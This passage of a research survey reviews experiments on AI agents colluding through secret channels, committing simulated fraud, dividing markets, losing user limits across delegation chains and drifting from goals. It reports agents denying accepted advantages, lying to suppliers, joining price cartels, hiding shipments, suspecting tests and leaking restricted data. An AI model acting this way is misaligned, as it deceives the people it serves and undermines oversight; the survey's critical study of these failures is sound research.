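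The neutral wording still offered private, exclusive access, but the two models that had refused now often accepted. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also answered differently depending on the wording. When only their public report was visible, some of them denied having accepted, although the acceptance was on record. An attacker is unlikely to label a tool unfair, so refusing a tool labelled unfair is weak evidence of safety.

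Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether the neutral wording makes models agree to anything by offering harmless analysis and guidance tools in the same neutral words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B accepted those only 0–37% of the time, against 49–100% for the secret tools. In a separate test, they offered helpful tools that were openly available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, so its earlier refusals seem to have been about fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

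The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The smallest models received each basic offer 500 times and the larger ones 100 times, but most answered the same way every time, so the repetitions add very little evidence, much less than the six wordings do. The setting also encourages acceptance, because Liar's Bar is a game of deception and the agents had instructions to maximise survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The open-weight models' acceptance rates did not change.

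Zeng and Rudzicz ran sequences of 50 games of Liar's Bar and 20 games of Cleanup to see what agents did with the tools, with three random seeds for each condition. In Liar's Bar, the tools became available at game 20. With the channel, the partners' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other, and 80% revealed their cards. These pacts are the clearest unprompted collusion in any of the experiments here, because the agents wrote the terms and largely kept to them. But only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, played these games, so the results don't show what a leading model would do with a channel it had accepted.

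### Fraud with a planted goal

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built much more of the misconduct into the set-up. Their benchmark covers 28 types of online fraud, such as lottery and romance scams, on a simulated social network built with the existing OASIS simulator. In the main set-up, 100 agents play ordinary users and ten play fraudsters. The fraudsters are instructed to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. They start with ready-made fraudulent posts and can recognise one another's posts. The fraudsters could choose whether to cooperate, but the harness also gave each of them the group's progress and shared lessons from earlier attempts, so the paper's description of their cooperation as spontaneous is a stretch.

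The benchmark measures harm as the share of users who lose money. That share was 41% with DeepSeek-R1 as the fraudsters, 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2–4% with several Llama and Qwen models. Most models hardly ever refused to take part. In private conversations, 64% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts succeeded, compared with 60% of DeepSeek-R1's, but DeepSeek-R1 reached more victims because it posted and commented far more in public.

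The most useful comparison for collusion kept the agents' fraudulent goal the same and varied only whether they could share information and plan in private. With DeepSeek-R1 agents, 41% of users lost money when the agents could do this, compared with 17% when they couldn't. A private channel can therefore make a group of agents that already has a fraudulent goal much more harmful.

It is less clear how precise these figures are, because the main results give one percentage per model with no measure of how much it varies between runs. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 11%, 12% or 15% in different comparisons that appear to use the same set-up, so gaps of a few points between models may be noise. The 24-point gap for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too large to be noise, but several simulations on each side would make it more convincing.

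One of the measures of collusion is also doubtful. Ren and colleagues counted how many fraudsters privately approached the same user. Two or more did so in 41% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 6% with DeepSeek-V3, which they take as a sign of closer collusion. But DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters made about 1.5 approaches per user on average. If ten agents made that many approaches at random, about 44% of users would hear from two or more of them. The 41% could therefore reflect only how many approaches the agents made.

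Fraud succeeded more often when contact lasted longer. DeepSeek-R1's success rate in private conversations rose from 11% with a limit of five rounds to 60% at 40 rounds. In a larger simulation with 1,000 users and 100 fraudsters, DeepSeek-V3 had defrauded 7% of users by step 50 and 17% by step 100, so a test that ended at step 50 would have missed more than half of the victims.

### Competing firms that cannot talk

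Of these experiments, the one in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did the least to set up collusion. Nobody told its two agents to collude, and they could not message each other. They ran competing firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which the price falls as total output rises. Each round, each agent decided how much to make of two products, with the goal of maximising profit. The agents could see past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes on their plans.

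The experiment builds on work by Lin and colleagues from 2024, in which each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Over 50 rounds, the firms divided the market almost completely, each specialising in the product it made more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the set-up with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, for 90 runs per condition. They compared each run with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. They classed half of the runs as severe collusion because these had far more specialisation than the equilibrium, or far more concentration of each product in one firm.

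Banning collusion in the agents' instructions barely helped. The severe share fell only to 44%, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score rose. In a third condition, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions, and the severe share dropped to 6%. This is good evidence that agents respond more to penalties than to a written rule, but weaker evidence that the penalties stopped collusion, because the program fined firms for the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion.

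It is also doubtful that specialisation was collusion. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of it, and each unit costs 40 for one firm to make and 50 for the other. At equilibrium, the lower-cost firm makes about 47 units and the other about 27, so the price is about 63. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled at around 80 units for the lower-cost firm and 5 for the other. Total output is then higher than at equilibrium, at 85 units, and buyers pay a lower price, 57.5. This outcome would still count as severe collusion under the scoring rules.

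The profits support the same conclusion. At equilibrium, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 per round. In the runs without a ban or penalties, they earned 79,829 in total on average, which is less than they would earn in 28 rounds at equilibrium. The runs presumably lasted at least 30 rounds, because the agents saw a rolling record of the previous 30. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original, the firms made little more than half of the equilibrium profit. Dividing a market without profiting from it looks at least as much like poor play as like a cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns that resemble collusion may come from imperfect exploration.

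A better test would be to make one firm enter its rival's product market for a few rounds. If the rival retaliated and then returned to the old market division once the firm withdrew, that would suggest an understanding between them. If the rival just adjusted its output to the new price, the division probably came from each firm learning separately.

### Whether collusion would last in real work

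These designs isolate causes well. Because only the channel changed, we can be fairly confident that it produced the extra plotting in *Colosseum*, and it is the most likely reason for the extra fraud victims. The experiments also show that leading models of 2025 would often accept a secret advantage. They do not show that agents doing ordinary work would set up a lasting conspiracy on their own.

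In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the partners or made them recognisable, so, as in the party games, the colluders did not have to find each other. When Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose, some chose badly. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hint but picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance.

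Colluders at work would also have to keep the arrangement going when circumstances changed. *Colosseum* can't test this because it involves only a single decision. The fraudsters had a standing instruction to cheat, so their persistence was also largely built into the experiment. The card players kept their pacts over about 30 games, but their partners and incentives stayed the same and their channel stayed open.

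An extra experiment by Ren and colleagues comes closest to testing whether collusion lasts. In each of five rounds, they removed a fifth of the fraudsters and showed the rest what the banned agents had posted. The remaining fraudsters adapted, and the share that the monitor caught fell from about 90% to 75%. So a group that has been given a goal can learn from losing members. It is unknown whether a pact that agents formed without prompting would survive the same treatment.

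A researcher could use the coder and reviewer in the simulated software firm to test whether collusion persists after the conditions that created it change. The two would work through hundreds of patches with a private channel but no instruction to collude. If the reviewer began to skip tests, the researcher would close the channel in some runs, replace the coder in others, and leave the rest unchanged. If the reviewer kept skipping tests for its old partner after the channel closed, but not for a new coder, the collusion would have outlasted the channel.

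## Experiments on delegation and errors passed between agents

Even without colluding, agents that delegate can go against somebody's wishes by accident, because each one acts on what the previous agent passed to it. Researchers have often measured how errors passed between agents affect a team's results, but rarely whether the limits a user set are preserved. Nobody appears to have measured how the length of the delegation chain alone affects whether those limits are preserved.

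### How agents delegate

In a typical system, a main agent receives the user's request, splits it up and sends each part to a subagent as a written brief. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for online research, the main agent calls a tool with the brief as its input. The harness then starts a subagent with a fresh context, so the brief is the subagent's only information about the task. The subagent sends back a report that leaves out its intermediate steps. Subagents cannot delegate further.

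*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 7,244 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 7.8% used a subagent, and no subagent started one of its own. The briefs given to subagents were about 2,600 characters long, and their reports were about 5,000. Long chains today therefore probably come from agents working one after another rather than from deep hierarchies.

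Delegation often helps. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed sets of files. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%.

Agents reword the task in each brief and report, and can lose limits on it in the process. For example, a manager might ask for lower hosting costs without harm to customers, but the last agent might be told only to cut costs by a fifth. Splitting a task can also hide its danger. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) took 80 tasks that had led to unsafe outcomes and varied how finely an orchestrator divided them. The orchestrator blocked 15 of the tasks when it described the whole job in one brief, but only 5 when it gave out a couple of steps at a time.

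Agents also drop uncertainty when they pass information on. *EAIR* tests this in EAIR-Worlds, a set of simulated business workflows. In one workflow, a finance manager personally favours a discount that the pricing committee has not approved. Agents write a summary of the deal, then a database entry, and eventually an email to the customer. Over 150 runs, 94% of the first summaries misstated how tentative the information was. Only 2% of those summaries misstated the decision itself, but 29% of the database entries that followed did. In a quarter of the runs, the final email was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Losing uncertainty at one step may therefore lead to factual errors at the next. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar loss in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment,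 where agents' summaries of their own memories keep conclusions and drop uncertainties.

The third loss concerns authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that subagents may delegate further, so authority has to pass along a chain of agents. If a brief omits who made the request, the subagent cannot apply that person's permissions.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each handoff keeps the user's intent with probability f, handoffs fail independently, and no later agent repairs a loss, then a chain of d handoffs keeps the intent with probability fᵈ. If f is 0.95, a check after each handoff that corrects 80% of errors raises it to 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.99.

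| Handoffs | Intent kept, no check | Intent kept, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

To keep the intent 90% of the time over 20 handoffs, a system could afford to lose it only about once in 190 handoffs.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for errors, 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ, where V is one agent's chance of returning a wrong result under attack. It presents the formula as a coarse upper bound, not a law for all chains.

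The best test of the formula uses a public collection of more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the runs for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and labelled the failures in each. For the test, handoffs were counted in 1,012 of the runs. The test used the group of labels called "inter-agent misalignment", which includes agents that leave their task or ignore what another agent told them. The estimate for f was 0.939, so about one brief in 16 went wrong. The table compares each framework's actual failure rate with the rate that this f implies at its median number of handoffs.

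| Framework | Median handoffs | Failures implied by f = 0.939 | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 4 | 22% | 63% |
| HyperAgent | 4 | 22% | 82% |
| AppWorld | 8 | 40% | 77% |
| ChatDev | 14 | 59% | 62% |
| Magentic | 17 | 66% | 60% |

The formula roughly fits ChatDev and Magentic, but this is weak confirmation because the estimate of f came almost entirely from those two systems. The other three failed far more often than the number of handoffs can explain, and He had to give each its own baseline failure rate. A system's design seems to matter at least as much as the length of its chains. The estimate of f may also be too pessimistic, because runs that go wrong tend to loop and so record more handoffs.

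### Why the formula can err in either direction

Errors are not independent if some tasks are harder to pass on than others. Suppose half of all tasks always keep their intent at a handoff and the other half lose it 10% of the time at each handoff. The average f is still 0.95, but after 20 handoffs 56% of chains keep the intent rather than 36%, because the losses are concentrated in the chains with harder tasks.

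Shared errors make checks less useful. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may misread a brief in the same way. If that cuts its catch rate from 80% to 20%, the five-handoff figure falls from 95% to 82%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and more so when they are accurate or share characteristics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A second model clearly does not provide an independent opinion, although multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem somewhat because they offer only a few ways to be wrong.

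Later agents can also repair a loss, especially if they can read the original evidence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three agents judge whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese officials. Every agent received the same official evidence, but only the first saw ten slanted social media comments. The comments shifted the first agent's opinion by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the third agent's by 0.078, which is 54% less. Agents often moved back towards their own reading of the evidence when it differed from the opinion they received.

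Agents also repeated the previous agent's opinion more often when both used the same model (76% of the time) than when they used different ones (53%). The experiment covered one political topic and ran each condition once, so the exact percentages may not generalise. In the discount workflow, agents stopped 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. This kind of recovery isn't possible in a simple chain, where losses are permanent.

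### Failed tasks and false memories

Most research on multi-agent failure starts from tasks that teams of agents got wrong. Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Each group appeared in more than half of the runs they collected. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used 3,211 failed runs to build a newer classification with 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find all its broad categories, but finding the rarest labels took thousands. If agents seldom lose a safety limit, a small sample could easily miss the failure.

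Failures are also hard to detect. In *MAESTRO* (2026), 75% of failures produced a plausible but unusable answer with no error message, and LLM judges disagreed about the causes. None of these classifications separately records whether a team finished its task by breaking the user's rules.

Estimates of how much teams of agents multiply errors vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). But the 2025 study reports that a team's error rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The larger factors probably refer to its separate measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

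Other experiments plant an error and test whether it spreads. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied the "Mandela effect", a false memory that many people share, such as the belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then in a group whose other members argued for a chosen wrong answer, and measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Depending on the condition, the model answered during the group conversation or later with only a summary of it, much as an agent does after a handoff.

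When the other agents had no special roles, GPT-5 gave up 27% of its correct answers during the conversation but only 3% after the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up 53% and 49%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 62% and 85%. Summarising can therefore reduce or increase a falsehood's influence, depending on the model. The figures for groups with assigned roles, such as a supposed expert, are less reliable. For GPT-5 after a summary, Xu and colleagues report that under 2% of correct answers changed but 39% of all answers were wrong. The model got only 18% wrong when alone, so the 2% and 39% figures can't both be right.

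Training a model to resist bad advice can make it reject good advice too. When Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only to resist the group, it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even though the group was right. Adding examples of good advice to the training cut this to about 1%. The study is good evidence that agents accept planted falsehoods, but it does not show how often falsehoods arise without being planted.

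Agents can also inherit a conclusion that was once reasonable but is now outdated. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave subagents all the evidence for a task, a correct conclusion, and up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the parent agent had withdrawn. With 32 copies, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 19 percentage points lower than with the evidence alone. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher with the inherited conclusions than without them. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left only the outdated one, the four models they tested followed it 69–97% of the time. A user who changes an instruction halfway through a job therefore depends on the correction reaching every subagent.

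### Longer chains

Several experiments vary the length of a chain. In the article-rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, each step lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through repeated translations and found that longer chains distorted it more, though stricter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion.

Instructions to be accurate can hide how much meaning is lost when agents pass on a message. In an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, the experimenters told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the game without that instruction, and the meaning decayed significantly faster. An experiment that includes such an instruction at every step will therefore give an overly optimistic estimate of f for systems that lack it.

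The longest chain comes from *Harness as a Language* (2026), in which agents answered exam questions about fictional lectures and handed the remaining work to a new subagent each time. In one system, each agent had to copy its instructions into the next brief, and after dozens of delegations two important instructions were missing. In another, the harness passed on the full history automatically, and an agent still answered correctly after 69 delegations. This compares individual runs, but it suggests that engineers can largely choose f. If the harness gives every agent the user's original words, they can't be lost in a paraphrase, although an agent may still ignore them.

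### Whether a safety limit survives

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Each of its 1,296 trials involved a fictional office task with an unmet condition, such as a security review required before sending a document outside the firm. A first agent identified the condition correctly every time. The experimenters then varied the handoff note, and a final agent chose an action without seeing the full policy.

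When the note included the full condition, the final agent never took a forbidden action. After "multihop compression", a simulated series of summaries, the condition was no longer binding in 97% of notes, and the agent took a forbidden action in 32% of trials. When the note left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the condition was weakened less often (77%), but the agent took forbidden actions more often (61%). The condition often remained in a milder form. In one case, the note described a missing approval as a formality, and the final agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

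Sun and colleagues also tried two remedies on a set of damaged notes. Restoring the full condition cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the final agent to check its authorisation cut them to 1.6%, but the notes stayed damaged, which a test that scored only the final action would not have detected, and any later agent that read them would face the same problem.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents lose limits in practice, because the experimenters chose kinds of note that were likely to weaken the condition, and the final agent's policy was to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as not binding. The percentages also don't show the effect of the number of hops, because a model wrote each multihop sequence in a single response, and the procedures with more hops also differed in wording and format.

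*EAIR* tested the loss of authority in 90 runs where one agent relayed a person's question to a specialist agent with wider access. In 70 of them, restricted information reached someone who had no right to it. The specialist could have asked what that person was allowed to see, but never did. When the researchers made the system pass along the person's permissions with the question, it leaked nothing in 20 new runs and still answered all 20 questions.

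In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of harmful user requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 31% of 49 such requests when working alone and 78% when one copy could delegate to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20% to 4%. Delegation may not be the only cause of DeepSeek's increase, because the delegating agent was also under pressure to perform. Since the user wanted the harm, the experiment tests whether agents refuse rather than whether they preserve a user's limits.

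The table shows what the main experiments score.

| Study | Handoffs | Outcome scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Varies by framework | Task failure |
| Xu and colleagues | None or one summary | Factual error |
| Hu and Ramachandran | One | Task accuracy |
| Hsu and colleagues | Two | Change of opinion |
| *Harness as a Language* | Up to 69 | Correct answers |
| Ying and colleagues | One | Harmful requests carried out |
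| *EAIR* | Set by each workflow | Breaches of company rules, separately from task success |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated | Weakened conditions and forbidden actions |

Most benchmarks designed for delegation measure task performance. *MS-Eval* (2026) scores whether an agent delegates when it should and how much delegation improves performance and cost, while *DecisionBench* (2026) scores the quality of the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) scores harm separately from task success, but allows only one level of delegation.

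### What a delegation testbed would measure

In the simulated software firm, the manager could ask for lower hosting costs and forbid anyone to delete backups. Researchers would pass the request through chains of one, five and twenty handoffs while keeping the amount of work, the tools and the wording of the instructions the same. They would separately record whether each brief still contained the ban, whether the backups still existed, and whether costs fell. They would need to measure costs because a team that did nothing would also leave the backups intact.

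They could then estimate f from the single handoffs and use it to predict the longer chains. If the ban survived in more chains than predicted, either later agents were repairing losses or the losses were concentrated in a few hard cases. Hiding the manager's original message from later agents would prevent most repairs and so help distinguish these explanations. Running the same chains with one model and then with several would show how much shared errors matter.

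No existing environment seems to do all this. EAIR-Worlds comes closest. Its code is public, it checks many outcomes against the environment's own records, and it separates breaches from task success. Its experiments varied incentives, deadlines and authority, but not the length of the chain. Its workflows share one runtime and logging format, so adding longer chains would probably take less work than building a new testbed.

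## Long-task evaluations and experiments on drift

An agent can drift from its instructions just by working for a long time, even if it never hands off any work. The evaluations with the longest tasks score whether agents finish the work or make money, not how they do it. Experiments that measure drift directly have used much shorter runs, and the most alarming figures on drift appear to come from a mathematical simulation rather than from running agents.

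### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can manage. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t. It can be written as:

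p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at one-hour tasks 80% of the time and at 16-hour tasks 20% of the time.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so human time explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. A model can therefore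 go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the other 26, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

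These problems affect individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### What the November 2026 update found

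*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

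Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The best models had still moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an agent has kept to the spirit of its instructions seems closer to these tasks than to coding, so a model's coding ability is a poor guide to how well it would judge drift.

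### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, and METR's tasks leave out most of what makes long work risky. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limits, one of its main authors at METR notes that every task in the suite at that time was self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involved back-and-forth with a person, so even a three-year horizon would not show whether a model could work for three years alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Agents in that suite also had no colleagues to collude with and nobody to brief, and no user changed the instructions halfway through.

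The figures also do not carry over easily to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with the task lengths that companies report from their own work, at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

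METR's reviewers check for one kind of misconduct, reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task. They rescore the affected runs to correct the measure of ability, but the resulting time horizon doesn't measure how often an agent cheated or whether it cheated more as the task went on.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench comes closer to continuous work. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent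 pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model outputs 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) on average. The agent keeps track with note-taking and reminder tools. Many of its decisions depend on earlier ones. For example, if it orders too much stock in March, it has less cash in April.

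Agents break down in several ways. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, which suggests that weaker ones slow down or overpay. Grok 4.3 lost almost all of its starting money, finishing with an average of $35. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Anyone who saw only its bank balance would probably miss these suspicions and conclude that it was bad at business.

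### Misconduct that the score misses

Vending-Bench scores only the final bank balance, so Andon Labs' staff read the transcripts to find out how agents earned money. The table combines the scores and conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct comes from the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
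|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

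GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol finished about $1,100 apart, which is roughly the margin of error on Astra's figure alone, so the score barely distinguishes an agent that never lied from one that lied and kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 also lied, and it earned the least of the five.

The agents are told that only their bank balance counts, so these results show what models do under strong pressure to make money. They are not yet evidence of drift. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 invented a current supplier's prices on day 6, which leaves little time for a gradual decline. In another, on day 200, it multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last supplier's prices. Grok 4.7's behaviour looks more like a route to drift, because it recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Like the refund exception in the simulated software firm, such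 a note can shape every later decision.

Researchers could test for drift by calculating each month's share of emails to suppliers that contain a lie. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This avoids blaming a model for forgetting, but it could miss some lies late in a run, because older prices will have dropped out of the context by then.

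Other benchmarks with long tasks also reward results. Google's Android Bench 2.0 tests how well agents handle complex engineering by giving them coding tasks that last several days (Daws, 2026, *Google’s Android Bench 2.0 tests AI models on complex tasks*). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and run real online businesses and compete on profit. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Logs from both benchmarks could help researchers study conduct, but they would still have to decide what counts as a failure and measure it over time.

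### A trading agent under pressure

The most thorough experiment on drift gives an agent one goal and then tempts it to follow another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put a model in charge of investments at a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Its standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and bought and sold stocks through tools. The goals conflicted by design, because one group of stocks suited low emissions and another suited profit.

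Arike and colleagues first ran the agent without any pressure to see how it invested by default. They then compared this baseline with three other conditions:

- **Pressure:** Over 30 quarters, the agent read news of rivals' success and emails from people unhappy with the fund's direction. None of these texts directly ordered it to change its goal. It also had to deal with distracting technical questions, and once it strayed, it saw news that praised its new strategy.
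- **Goal switching:** The agent had to pursue profit temporarily, for up to 64 quarters, as a step towards its emissions goal. Once the fund reached a set size, it was supposed to notice and go back to cutting emissions for ten quarters.
- **Both:** The agent faced pressure to keep pursuing profit after it should have switched back.

Arike and colleagues calculated drift from the agent's trades, so they didn't need to trust its own account of its goal. For drift through action, they took the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal, which they call φ:

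drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Drift through inaction, which applies only after a goal switch, is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks the agent should have sold.

All four models drifted in at least some conditions. The table shows their scores when they were given a plainly stated profit goal and pressured to cut emissions, and their behavior after a goal switch.

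| Model | Drift score under pressure | After a goal switch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through action in 240 runs, slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift after longer periods of pursuing profit |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | Almost entirely through inaction unless pressure was added |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

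Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one test and the best in the other, so these results don't support a single ranking of models by how easily they drift. The wording of the goal probably explains much of the reversal. The instructions in the goal-switching tests always stated the goal emphatically. When Arike and colleagues used similar wording in the pressure test, telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions, drift almost disappeared.

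### What the drift score measures

Because the wording affected the results, some of the high drift scores under pressure may reflect how the model resolved an ambiguous instruction. A fund manager told plainly to maximise profit might reasonably pay some attention to unhappy stakeholders who say the fund should care about emissions. Messages that appealed to the model's helpfulness, for instance by mentioning pension funds, also had more effect than blunt demands. Goal switching gives cleaner evidence because the instructions specify what the agent should do and when.

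The scoring also does not distinguish a gradual slide from an immediate change. Suppose the baseline is 80%. An agent that puts 60% of its budget into suitable stocks every quarter scores 0.2, and so does one that starts at 80% and falls steadily to 40%, if its budget is the same each quarter. Only the second agent drifts gradually. Arike and colleagues do plot the score over the course of the run, which helps, but each point includes all the earlier quarters.

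Small scores may also be noise, because the formula turns negative differences into zeros before averaging. If pressure had no effect, but the share that an agent invests in suitable stocks varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would still be about 0.06. This bias is far too small to explain scores of 0.5 or 0.9.

### What might cause it

After a goal switch, the agent still had its original instructions in context but kept acting as if the temporary goal applied. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* describes a similar problem, "binding drift", in which the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to the right thing. Arike and colleagues tested three possible causes of the agent's behavior.

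The drift may have occurred simply because the instructions were too far back in the text. One experiment tested this by replacing the period of profit-seeking with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it.

Another possible explanation for drift is that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues tested this by keeping the messages to the agent but replacing its replies with random strings. Models did worse the more random replies they had seen, and those that had drifted most before were generally the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence does not fully support the conclusion that pattern-matching is the main cause of drift.

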